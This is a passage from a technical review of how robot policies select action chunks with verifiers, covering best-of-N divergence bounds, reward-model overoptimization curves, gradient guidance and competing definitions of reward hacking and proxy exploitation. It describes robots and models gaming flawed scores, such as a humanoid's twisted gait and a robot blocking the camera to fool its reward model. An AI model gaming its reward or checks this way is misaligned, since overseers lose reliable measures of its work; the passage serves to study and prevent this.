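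What HDH estimates also differs slightly from what happens at run time. Its training data show the outcome when the unaided policy continues after a chunk, whereas at run time the robot continues with more selection. Unlike the VGAS training target, HDH's does not account for that later selection. The difference is probably small with only two candidates per query.

Each task has its own verifier, which does not take the instruction as input. The network has only about 845,000 trainable parameters because it reuses image features the policy has already computed. It added 5.4% to the median time per query in simulation.

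On four LIBERO tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 78.8% of episodes, a random choice between two candidates in 77.5%, and HDH's choice in 82.3%. Each figure comes from 600 episodes. HDH's gain of 3.5 points over the policy is about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are treated as independent, so this result alone is modest evidence. A version of HDH without the history reached 80.3%.

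The real-robot result is stronger. With HDH, average success over three tasks rose from 44.7% to 67.3% (from 67 to 101 successes in 150 trials), which would be very unlikely by chance. The largest gain, from 64% to 94%, came on putting a plush toy on a plate. In some trials the policy alone closed the gripper before reaching the toy, while the robot with HDH kept approaching. HDH could correct this timing because it compares whole chunks from the policy, each with its own gripper commands. The real-robot tests did not include a random-choice control.

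All the experiments used two candidates. The paper explicitly leaves open how the verifier would perform with more, so the tests do not show whether a score trained on real outcomes degrades less than one trained on distance as the number of candidates grows.

### A path drawn on the camera image

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that relies on the general knowledge of an existing vision-language model instead of training a verifier. At the start of a task, the model identifies the relevant objects from the first camera image and the instruction. A detector locates these objects, and the model then proposes five to ten points in the image that the gripper should pass through. The points form a path that stays fixed for the whole attempt.

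At each replanning step, the robot samples five chunks from the policy. The software projects the gripper movement that each chunk would produce onto the image and measures its distance from the nearest part of the path. The robot selects the chunk with the smallest distance. The vision-language model runs only at the start, so scoring takes less than a millisecond.

The score is easy to interpret, and it is easy to see what it misses. Gripper positions along the same line of sight appear at the same point in the image, so a gripper well above an object can seem to touch it. The distance also ignores the gripper's rotation and whether it is open. A chunk that kept the gripper still at a point on the path would have a distance of zero despite making no progress. An appendix describes a fuller version in which the gripper has to reach the points in order, which should prevent that last problem.

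An error in the path would affect every choice in the attempt. If the model draws a path to the wrong object, for example, the verifier will prefer movements towards that object at each step, although it can only choose among movements the policy proposes. Zhang and Shah note that the fixed path may fail when the scene changes quickly. They also tested a version whose points move with the objects, but the fixed path did better in simulation.

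VERITAS raised success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, figures that appear to be percentage points. The real-robot tests covered two policies, with two tasks each and 50 trials per task. The largest gain in simulation came on block stacking, the hardest of the four tasks. Zhang and Shah suggest that a policy's samples vary more on harder tasks, which gives selection a wider range of candidates to choose from. Success in simulation generally rose with the number of candidates and levelled off beyond eight.

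A general-purpose model could instead judge the candidates directly at every step. The HDH experiments tested this with two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which chose between the same kind of paired candidates. Neither had a higher average success rate than HDH, though GPT-5 ran on only 60 episodes. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 7.4 seconds per query and GPT-5 almost 28 seconds, compared with about 0.7 seconds for HDH. A robot that must act several times per second can't wait that long, which is a practical reason to consult the large model once and then measure distances.

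### The policy's own confidence

*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MG-Select, which selects action chunks without a separate verifier. It works with policies that generate a chunk as a sequence of tokens, each drawn from a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary. Jang and colleagues found that the simplest confidence-based method, picking the chunk to which the policy gives the highest probability, helps in some cases, but that a fine-tuned policy often concentrates its probability so heavily that repeated draws give the same chunk.

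MG-Select instead compares two predictions from the same policy. For token i, P_i is the usual distribution, given the images, the robot's state, the instruction and the tokens so far. Q_i is the distribution when the software hides the instruction, the robot's state or both. The score of a chunk is the sum

C = Σ KL(Q_i ‖ P_i)

over its first few tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In a toy case with two possible tokens, suppose the policy without the instruction gives each a probability of 0.5. If the instruction changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 nats, the natural-logarithm unit. If it changes it only to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. A high score thus means that the hidden information makes the policy much more decided.

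By this definition, candidates' scores can differ only from the second token on, because both distributions for the first token are the same whichever token the policy then draws. Consistent with this, an ablation on the 24 simulated household tasks of RoboCasa found that scoring by the first token alone gave 44.1% success, about the same as the 43.8% from a single sample. Scoring by the first five tokens gave 48.1%. Adding more of the later tokens reduced the benefit. In this policy, the early tokens describe the broad shape of a movement and the later ones its fine detail.

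The score uses no labels from demonstrations or outcomes. The policy alone scores its own candidates, so the score can't correct an error that the policy makes with high confidence. If the policy has learned to associate an instruction with the wrong object, hiding the instruction may change its prediction sharply, and a high-confidence movement towards that object would score well.

The best version of the "verifier-free" method also requires training. It fine-tunes the policy with the instruction or state randomly hidden, so that the policy can predict sensibly without them. In RoboCasa, with 100 demonstrations per task, selection without this extra training raised success from 40.2% to 43.7%. With the training, selecting among four candidates reached 48.1%. Picking the most probable chunk reached 46.8%, so ordinary likelihood could provide much of the gain from selection.

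On a real Franka arm, MG-Select raised average success on familiar tasks from 37.5% to 47.9%. On two tasks with unfamiliar objects, it raised success from 53.1% to 71.9%, but each task had only 16 trials, so the gain amounts to six more successes. *VeriSpace* again reported smaller gains, with MG-Select raising OpenVLA from 37.0% to 39.0% and π0-FAST from 57.0% to 57.5%.

Jang and colleagues tested more candidates than most. Success in RoboCasa was 46.2% with two candidates, 48.1% with four, 46.1% with sixteen and 48.4% with 64. Much of this variation could be due to chance, and success did not steadily rise or fall after four. On the eight pick-and-place tasks alone, success was highest with 64 candidates, at 33.3%. This method therefore shows no decline up to 64, perhaps because the candidates were already similar. The policy sampled them at a low temperature of 0.5, which favours its more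 likely tokens.

### How each score could part from success

The mismatches in this table are possibilities to look for, based on what each score measures. The experiments above did not isolate them.

| System | What a high score stands for | Candidates normally used | Success as candidates increase | Foreseeable mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | Small distance from the demonstrated action | 16 on the real arm | No curve reported | A good action by another route scores badly |
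| VeriSpace | The same distance, estimated with depth and written reasoning | 8 | Nearly flat from 8 to 32 | A small deviation into an obstacle outscores a larger, harmless one |
| HDH | Success in earlier attempts after similar actions | 2 | Only 2 tested | An action that merely accompanied success gets credit for it |
| VERITAS | Gripper movement close to a path in the first image | 5 | Level beyond 8 | The gripper matches the path in the image but is at the wrong depth |
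| MG-Select | The instruction or robot state makes the policy more decided | 4 | No clear trend from 4 to 64 | The policy is confident about the wrong object |

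## How far selection can move an imitation policy

When a verifier's score does not match real success, the damage depends on how strongly selection favours high scores. That depends on how many candidates the robot draws, how many decisions it makes in an episode, and how broad the candidates' distribution is. The mathematics of best-of-N helps to test the argument that an imitation-trained policy keeps selection safe whatever the verifier's faults, because it proposes only the kinds of action that people demonstrated.

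### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is the distance that selection moves the robot's actions away from the base policy, in the direction of higher scores. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence. If p(a) is the probability that the base policy produces action a in some state, and π(a) is the probability that the robot executes it after selection, then

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/p(a))

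The sum runs over all actions and becomes an integral when actions are continuous. It is zero when selection changes nothing. At 1 nat, the actions the robot executes are typically about 2.7 times as likely with selection as under the base policy alone.

Divergence from the imitation policy doesn't by itself measure selection pressure. Adding noise to the policy raises the divergence without favouring high scores, and choosing at random among 75 draws from the policy leaves the divergence at zero.

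### The best-of-N distribution

Let F(a) be the probability that a fresh draw from the base policy scores no higher than action a. The best of N independent draws scores no higher than a only if all N draws do, which has probability F(a)ᴺ. When no two actions have the same score, differentiating gives the distribution of the executed action:

π(a) = N · F(a)ᴺ⁻¹ · p(a)

Selection makes the highest-scoring action N times as likely as before. With N = 5, it makes an action with a median score about 0.31 times as likely.

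Under the base policy, v = F(a) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the divergence is

KL = ∫₀¹ N vᴺ⁻¹ · log(N vᴺ⁻¹) dv = log N − (N − 1)/N

The factor N inside the logarithm contributes log N. The power of v contributes −(N − 1)/N, because the average of log v under the new distribution is −1/N and the exponent multiplies it by N − 1.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a policy passes a mug on the left or the right with equal probability, and the verifier scores every left-hand pass 1 and every right-hand pass 0. With five candidates, the robot goes left 31 times out of 32. The divergence is then 0.55 nats rather than the formula's 0.81, and it cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates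 the robot draws.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs, which include most robot commands. With continuous commands and finely graded scores, ties are rare, so the formula is nearly exact.

| Candidates (N) | Where the report has met this number | KL per decision | KL over 40 decisions, at most | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw, at most |
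|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | HDH | 0.19 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | VERITAS | 0.81 | 32 | 83% |
| 8 | VeriSpace | 1.20 | 48 | 89% |
| 50 | V-GPS on the real arm | 2.93 | 117 | 98% |
| 75 | Khattar and colleagues | 3.33 | 133 | 99% |

The last column follows from another result of Beirami and colleagues. If we draw one more action from the policy, each of the N + 1 actions is equally likely to get the verifier's highest score, so the selected action outscores the new one with probability N/(N + 1). The action with the higher score may not do better at the task.

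The divergence in nats measures how selective the choice is, not how far the arm moves. Suppose the gripper's sideways offset follows a normal distribution and a faulty verifier prefers offsets to the left. The verifier's top choice among 75 draws lies on average 2.4 standard deviations to the left, and the divergence is 3.33 nats whatever the standard deviation. For a precise policy with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the shift is 2.4 mm and probably harmless. If the standard deviation is 3 cm, the shift is about 7 cm and the gripper misses.

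### From one decision to a whole episode

The divergences of successive decisions add up over an episode. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the robot's actions and of the world's responses. The probability of each response to a given action is the same whether or not a verifier chose the action, so these factors cancel when we divide the episode's probability with the verifier by its probability without it. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Beirami and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models that select text block by block, where the total divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times the formula above.

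A full-length episode in the experiments of Khattar and colleagues has 40 decisions, so the total KL divergence from the imitation policy is at most about 32 nats at N = 5 and 133 nats at N = 75. V-GPS selects at every control step and makes 40 selections in eight seconds.

If the robot could instead sample whole episodes and keep the best one, it would need about 300 trillion episodes to reach 32 nats. Selecting among five chunks at a time can therefore produce action sequences that the base policy would almost never produce, even though each chunk is ordinary.

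The comparison overstates the effect of selection. The verifier scores only the next few steps, so the robot does not find the best of 300 trillion episodes. Much of the divergence may also come from choosing between nearly identical action chunks, since a policy's samples hardly differ while the arm moves through free space.

### The exponential tilt

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a starting policy. It looks for the policy π that maximises

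E[r(a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ p)

where r is the score, E is the average over actions from π, and λ is the price of each nat. The solution is the exponential tilt of the starting policy:

π*(a) = p(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(a) = λ log(π*(a)/p(a)) + λ log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the solution. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, note that tilts achieve the best possible trade-off between expected score and divergence, which many reinforcement-learning methods aim for.

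Best-of-N is also a tilt. Its weight N · F(a)ᴺ⁻¹ equals N · exp((N − 1) · log F(a)), so log F(a) replaces the score and λ = 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N is therefore the exact solution to a KL-penalised problem in which only an action's rank counts. Going from 5 candidates to 75 lowers λ, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, from 1/4 to 1/74.

Best-of-N uses only the ranks of the scores, so the size of the top candidate's lead has no effect. Suppose a fault in the verifier gives one rare action a score 20 points above all the others. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies that action's probability, relative to the others, by about 485 million. Best-of-75 multiplies it by at most 75. But best-of-N favours the top candidate just as strongly when its lead is tiny and due to noise.

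Soft best-of-N uses the size of the scores and comes closer to the ordinary tilt. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With many samples, soft selection in V-GPS at temperature β would therefore approach the target distribution of reinforcement learning with λ = β for a single decision scored by the same critic. Over a whole episode the two can differ, because reinforcement learning can also account for how the current action affects later ones.

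### Curves from language models

Language-model researchers were the first to measure in detail how true quality changes as this pressure grows. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models on its preferences. They optimised against the proxies with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning and tracked the gold reward, which rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined.

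With d for the square root of the divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The whole gain has gone at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

Reinforcement learning improved the gold reward more slowly per nat of divergence than best-of-N did, and also degraded it more slowly. A robot's 32 nats of selection are therefore not equivalent to 32 nats of training. However, the relationship between the proxy score and the gold score was similar for both methods. Adding a KL penalty to the training raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

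*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Quality can apparently decline this way even without an explicit score to optimise.

More recent work relates the decline to the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

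σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of preference comparisons, and q is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to the prompt. The limit on K holds because a given amount of divergence can only move an average so far into the tail of a normal distribution. The limit on M holds because the comparisons carry no information about responses that never appeared in them, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses.

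In their experiments, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller proxies on them. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and tilting. They conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The advice transfers to robots only if the labels reflect what people want. For example, more comparisons would improve RoboMonkey's estimate of how close an action is to a demonstration, but they can't show when the closest action is wrong. The constants from language experiments don't transfer, but a similar rise and fall appears in the V-GPS results with an IQL critic on the eggplant task.

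### Coverage and the verifier's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a theory of when more candidates help. The effect depends on ε, the root-mean-square error of the score on ordinary draws from the base policy p, and on coverage, which measures how readily p produces good actions. For a better policy π* that one would like to match, the coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(a)/p(a) over actions a drawn from π*. A large C means poor coverage.

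For example, suppose 20% of a robot policy's chunks would succeed, and let π* be the policy that produces only those chunks, in their original proportions. Then π* produces each successful chunk five times as often as the base policy does, so C = 5.

Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough relative to C, the expected shortfall of best-of-N against π* is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε

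where R is the range of the rewards. The first term falls as N grows, because a good candidate becomes more likely to be in the set. The second term rises, and the reason follows from the best-of-N distribution. Selection makes no action more than N times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error of the scores by at most a factor of N, and the typical error by at most √N. On a scale from 0 to 1, a verifier with an error of 0.05 on ordinary draws could be wrong by up to 0.11 on average about the actions chosen from five, and by up to 0.43 about those chosen from 75.

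That is a worst case, in which the errors fall mostly on actions that the verifier overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that such cases exist and that the loss in them grows with √N, up to logarithmic factors. In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-N first improved a language model's accuracy and then reduced it as N increased.

The guarantee improves under uniform coverage, where even the largest value of π*(a)/p(a) is moderate. The first term then shrinks exponentially with N. For the 20% policy, the ratio is 5 for every successful chunk, so uniform coverage holds. With ε = 0.05, the best N is in theory about 5 × log(1/0.05), or 15, up to a constant factor. More candidates than that hardly improve the chance of including a good one, while the possible error keeps growing.

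Huang and colleagues warn that the best N may be impossible to know in practice, especially for each individual prompt. For a robot, the best N would change from moment to moment, because a policy may almost always succeed in free space but rarely succeed at a difficult grasp.

### Every candidate is one the policy could have produced

The argument that imitation makes selection safe has four premises. The most solid is that best-of-N can only choose among actions sampled from the base policy. If that policy produces a dangerous action with probability x, the robot executes it with probability at most 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ, which is never more than Nx. With 75 candidates, an action that the policy would take once in a million decisions can occur at most 75 times in a million, however bad the verifier is. Reinforcement learning has no such limit without an added constraint, because training can keep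 raising an action's probability.

The guarantee is weak for more common errors. An error that the policy proposes once in 100 samples has a 53% chance of appearing among 75 candidates (1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.53). If that rate held throughout an episode of 40 decisions, the verifier would have to reject the error in about 21 of them.

An error among the candidates does no harm unless the verifier scores it highest. Executing one sample from the policy gives a 1% chance of the error at each decision. To match that rate with 75 candidates, the verifier must rank another action above the error in about 98% of the sets that contain it. With five candidates, the error appears in only 4.9% of sets, and the verifier must reject it in about 80% of them. Sampling more candidates therefore requires a verifier that is more reliable on the policy's rare mistakes, which may seldom appear in training data drawn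 from ordinary behaviour.

### Demonstrations contain no gaming

A cloned policy's candidates are unlikely to include an exploit that needs an elaborate or unnatural movement. The policy imitates demonstrations, and a person steering a robot arm by remote control has no reason to exploit the errors of a verifier that may not exist yet. In reinforcement learning, a robot finds exploits by trying movements that nobody demonstrated and repeating whatever scores well. Imitating normal walking would hardly have produced the twisted gait of Bora's humanoid.

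An exploit requires only an action whose score is too high, so it can arise from an unintended flaw in the policy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACG* that human demonstrations contain jerks, pauses and jitter, and that flow-matching policies are expressive enough to learn them. Suppose a policy has learned to pause occasionally, and the verifier uses the simple distance score of VERITAS, which is perfect for a gripper at rest on the path. The verifier may select a pause at one decision after another, and the robot would then stand still, even though the demonstrators only paused briefly.

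The candidate actions come from a network that generalises imperfectly to new scenes, so they can differ from the demonstrated actions. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how policies that work in familiar scenes fail near an obstacle, on a shifted surface or in mild clutter. Such a failure can produce a movement towards the wrong object even if every demonstrator chose the right one. The candidates do all come from the imitation policy, but that doesn't determine whether the verifier will overrate them.

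### N is small

Most of the robot systems described so far use between two and sixteen candidates, partly because the robot has to act quickly. Selection pressure grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 5 to 75 multiplies the work by 15 but adds only 2.5 nats per decision. These are good reasons not to expect extreme behaviour from a single decision if the verifier is reasonably accurate.

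Over an episode, the effect of a small but consistent preference can still build up. Suppose half of a policy's chunks drift slightly to the left and half to the right, and a faulty verifier always scores the left-drifting ones higher. Without selection, the chance that all 40 chunks in an episode drift left is about one in a trillion. With five candidates for each chunk, at least one drifts left 31 times out of 32, so the chance of 40 left-drifting chunks in a row rises to 28%. A real policy would probably start to propose corrections as the arm moved off course, so the true figure should be lower, but the example shows that choosing from only five candidates does little to limit a fault that repeats.

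The number of candidates that can safely be sampled also depends on the verifier. Eight were too many for VGAS's plain critic, but 50 were not too many for V-GPS's Cal-QL critic on the eggplant task. An engineer can't tell whether a given number is safe without knowing how large the verifier's errors are and which actions they favour.

### Replanning corrects mistakes

A robot that replans every five steps can soon choose again after a poor chunk, from candidates suited to its new position. Verifier errors that vary randomly between decisions should also partly cancel. A language model that selects a complete answer cannot choose again, so the danger for robots may be smaller than the curves of Gao and colleagues suggest.

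Replanning works when the next set of scores is better than the last. If the verifier has mistaken the top drawer for the middle one, new pictures of the same cabinet will probably lead to the same mistake, and replanning gives the robot more chances to act on it. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, the robot replanned throughout, but the number of episodes with at least two unsafe choices that the verifier had predicted to be safe still rose with N.

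Some mistakes also can't be undone. If each decision carries a 0.5% chance of knocking over a glass, the chance of doing so at least once in 40 decisions is 18%. Replanning protects well against small, reversible position errors, but poorly against collisions, drops and persistent misreadings of the scene.

### Widened proposals

All the limits so far assume that the candidates come from the base policy. When a system draws them from a wider distribution, best-of-N can make an action at most N times as likely as it was under that distribution, which may already favour actions the policy almost never takes.

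Raising the temperature is the simplest way to widen the range of candidate actions. Wang and colleagues describe a policy raised to a power, p(a)^α, and then tilted towards actions with higher scores. Values of α below 1 flatten the policy and make unusual actions more likely. At α = 0, the score alone determines which actions are favoured. Values above 1 concentrate the candidates on the policy's most likely actions.

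Even a small increase in the noise can matter, because the divergence adds up across the many numbers in an action chunk. *Verify, Act, Distill* uses noise with 1.2 times the usual standard deviation, which adds a divergence of ½(1.44 − 1 − log 1.44), or about 0.038 nats, for each number in the noise vector. For a hypothetical chunk of ten commands with seven numbers each, the 70 numbers add about 2.6 nats before any selection. Choosing the best of eight adds at most 1.2 nats. The wider noise would therefore move the robot further from its policy than the selection would, although it wouldn't favour high scores.

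Fitted distributions can go even further. RoboMonkey's Gaussian can put candidates between two routes that the policy keeps apart, so it is no longer true that every candidate is one the policy could have produced. Widening the range of candidates can also help by adding good actions that the policy rarely proposes.

### Gradient guidance

Selection leaves each candidate as the policy generated it. Gradient guidance changes the action during generation by pushing it in the direction that raises the score fastest. Both methods keep the policy's weights fixed, but guidance can produce an action the policy would not have sampled.

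Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, apply this to SmolVLA. They first ran the policy 40 times on each task and trained a critic on the successes and failures. At each of the policy's ten denoising steps, the software estimates the finished chunk â and computes the gradient g of the critic's score with respect to it. It then changes the flow's velocity v to

v − clip(g)/β

where clip(g) shortens the gradient to a length of at most 1, and β = 2. The sign is negative because this sampler runs backwards in time, from noise to action.

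Guiding the policy with a critic raised success from 60.0% to 82.5% across six tasks on a real robot, with 40 episodes per task for each method. With changed lighting or an extra object on the table, success rose from 34.2% to 49.2%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the critic's direction with a random one of the same length on three tasks, success fell about 13 points below the unguided policy's, while the critic's direction raised it by 25 points. A critic without camera input lowered success by about 21 points on two tasks, so guidance from a bad score can do considerable harm.

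Yang and colleagues found that the corrections were only 3% to 5% of the typical distance between two of the policy's samples for the same scene. If those samples spread equally in all 400 dimensions of the action chunk, a shift of this size would be a divergence of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 nats, similar to choosing among two to five candidates. Real policies vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true divergence could be far larger. This uneven variation might also explain why random pushes did harm, since they can move an action in directions where the policy hardly varies. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the samples it chooses from.

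VLS uses guidance to go beyond what the policy would do on its own. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a reward function for each, based on points located in three dimensions. The gradient of that function, multiplied by a strength λ, steers the policy in scenes unlike its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that choosing among finished candidates is inefficient when a task requires precise positioning, because few candidates will be precise enough. They report gains of up to 31 percentage points on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of long tasks, and up to 13 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the layout and instructions of familiar tasks.

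Guidance thus helps most where good actions are rare among the policy's samples, which is also where the policy protects least against a wrong score. Designers can limit the guidance. *Guided Action Flow* clips the gradient, and *TraceFlow* (2026), which steers towards recorded successes and away from recorded failures, bounds its guidance and applies it only in the early steps of generation. These limits restrict the size of each adjustment, but they don't establish in advance how much more likely an action can become. Best-of-N over the base policy guarantees that no action becomes more than N times as likely at any one decision.

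## What counts as proxy exploitation when the weights stay fixed

A useful definition of proxy exploitation has to exclude robot failures unrelated to action selection and errors in a verifier's score that do no harm. It also has to rest on measurable quantities.

### Two scores for the same action

The verifier in Khattar and colleagues' experiments is a physics simulator with deliberate errors. It predicts the next five control steps for each candidate and computes a score from that prediction. Khattar and colleagues then score the selected candidate again, using the same rule in an accurate simulator, and call the result its clean reward. Let P_N be the average proxy score of the actions selected from N candidates, and G_N the average clean reward of the same actions. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when the gap between the two grows and neither the clean reward nor the robot's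 results match the rise in P_N. In the clearest case, for two numbers of candidates N₁ < N₂,

P_N₂ > P_N₁ and G_N₂ ≤ G_N₁

Both scores describe the same action, so any difference between them comes from the verifier's errors. The clean reward covers only five control steps, so it is still not the true outcome. Khattar and colleagues therefore also record task completion and safety violations over whole episodes.

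A more general definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average total proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average total true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if improving it could make the true result worse, even if that has never happened. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains every possible randomised policy, two rewards are always hackable unless one of them is constant. Best-of-N gives a much smaller set, with one policy for each value of N that an engineer might use.

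*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) treats that standard as too strict and defines hacking relative to a base policy instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below what the base policy achieves.

The definitions disagree about some simple cases. In this hypothetical table, the proxy score rises with N throughout, and the success rate serves as both the clean and the true reward.

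| Success at N = 1, 10 and 75 | Khattar and colleagues | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | Hacking | No hacking | No hacking |
| 50%, 60%, 55% | Hacking | Hacking | No hacking |
| 50%, 60%, 40% | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking |

The middle row matters in practice because an engineer who chose 75 candidates would get a robot that performs worse than with ten, though still better than with no selection. The top row is a more doubtful case of proxy exploitation, since selection did no harm there.

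### Failures already present without selection

The base policy of Khattar and colleagues completed its task safely in 43.8% of episodes when it drew a single candidate, and violated a safety constraint in 10.3%. Those failures can't be exploitation, because nothing had selected the actions. The base policy in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) opened the requested drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The evidence for exploitation is therefore a change in the failure rate as the number of candidates, N, grows, rather than a single case of a robot with a verifier opening the wrong drawer.

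If the candidates come from a wider distribution than the single-sample policy, a random choice among them is a fairer baseline than that policy, since noisier candidates can be worse before any scoring. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) separates this loss from exploitation because it occurs even with a perfect scorer.

Demonstrations can also contain gaming. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which led its reward model to score it wrongly. Some datasets may include recordings of robots that learned such tricks from rewards, and a policy that imitated those recordings would reproduce the tricks at N = 1, without any verifier. A verifier that relied on a similar camera view might then select the tricks more often than the policy alone would produce them, and only that increase would count as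 exploitation by selection.

### Accepted and missed violations

A verifier can also select a harmful action even when it predicts the harm correctly. Khattar and colleagues score each candidate as R = ½S + ½T, where S measures safety and T measures progress on the task. S equals −n/5, where n is the number of predicted violations, with a minimum of −1.

In a hypothetical example, candidate A grasps a cup but touches a person's hand during one control step. It gets T = 0.6 and S = −0.2, for a weighted total of 0.2. Candidate B moves closer to the cup without touching anything and gets T = 0.2 and S = 0, for a weighted total of 0.1. The robot executes A. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice, because the verifier predicts the violation but the task score outweighs it. A perfect simulator would lead to the same choice, so the fault lies in how T and S are weighted.

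In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation but the action causes one. Suppose B's progress is 0.5, giving it a total of 0.25. With an accurate simulator, B would score higher than A, whose clean reward is 0.2. If the simulator misplaces the hand and predicts no contact, A scores 0.3 and is selected instead. Khattar and colleagues treat missed choices as the form of reward hacking they study, but some would have happened even with accurate predictions. With B's original score of 0.1, the robot would execute A whether or not the verifier predicted the contact.

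For Skalse and colleagues, a proxy can be hackable because it weights parts of a task wrongly. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3. The proxy gives 1 for each room, so cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5).

Khattar and colleagues' clean reward uses the same weights as the proxy, so it can't reveal a mistake in those weights, although whole-episode violation rates can. Their narrower use of "proxy exploitation" is more helpful for diagnosing a verifier, because better predictions would prevent a violation the verifier failed to predict, but not one it predicted and the weights allowed.

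### Overestimating a good choice

Suppose five chunks would open the middle drawer equally well, and each should score 0.60. The verifier adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of five such errors averages about 1.2 standard deviations, so the top-scoring chunk gets about 0.72 on average. With 75 equally good chunks, the highest error averages about 2.4 standard deviations, and the top score averages about 0.84. The drawer opens just as well in both cases, so the inflated score doesn't worsen the robot's performance.

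Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this effect in decision analysis, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to disappoint. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers unequal options too. Let v be an option's true value and ṽ its estimate. If i is the option with the highest estimate and k is the one that is truly best, then

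ṽᵢ − vᵢ ≥ ṽᵢ − vₖ ≥ ṽₖ − vₖ

The first step holds because vₖ is at least vᵢ, and the second because ṽᵢ is at least ṽₖ. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first averages zero or more. The winner's estimate is therefore either too high or exactly right on average.

The size of the effect depends on how much the errors differ between candidates. If poor lighting lowers all 75 scores by 0.2, the ranking stays the same and selection adds no overestimate. Bakshi and Bose therefore measure how much a scorer's error varies across the candidates rather than its overall size.

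A large gap between proxy and clean reward is therefore weak evidence of harm. With noise in the predicted object positions and 75 candidates, Khattar and colleagues found a gap of 0.170, while the proxy scores within a set of candidates had a standard deviation of 0.110. If all of that variation were independent, normally distributed error, picking the highest-scoring of 75 equally good candidates would produce a gap of about 0.26.

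The equally good chunks still meet Khattar and colleagues' condition for the clearest case, since P_N rises while G_N stays the same. Their definition is too broad here. Clean reward could stay flat because the candidates were equally good or because the verifier failed to find the better ones, and scoring every candidate accurately would show which. A fall in clean reward over the same states is much stronger evidence of exploitation.

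### When errors make the choice worse

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being good once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal.

The simplest is the regressional case, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Let M = G + ξ, where M is the score, G is the true value and ξ is an independent error with an average of zero. If both parts follow normal distributions, and G has mean μ, then

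E[G | M = m] = μ + (m − μ) · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ))

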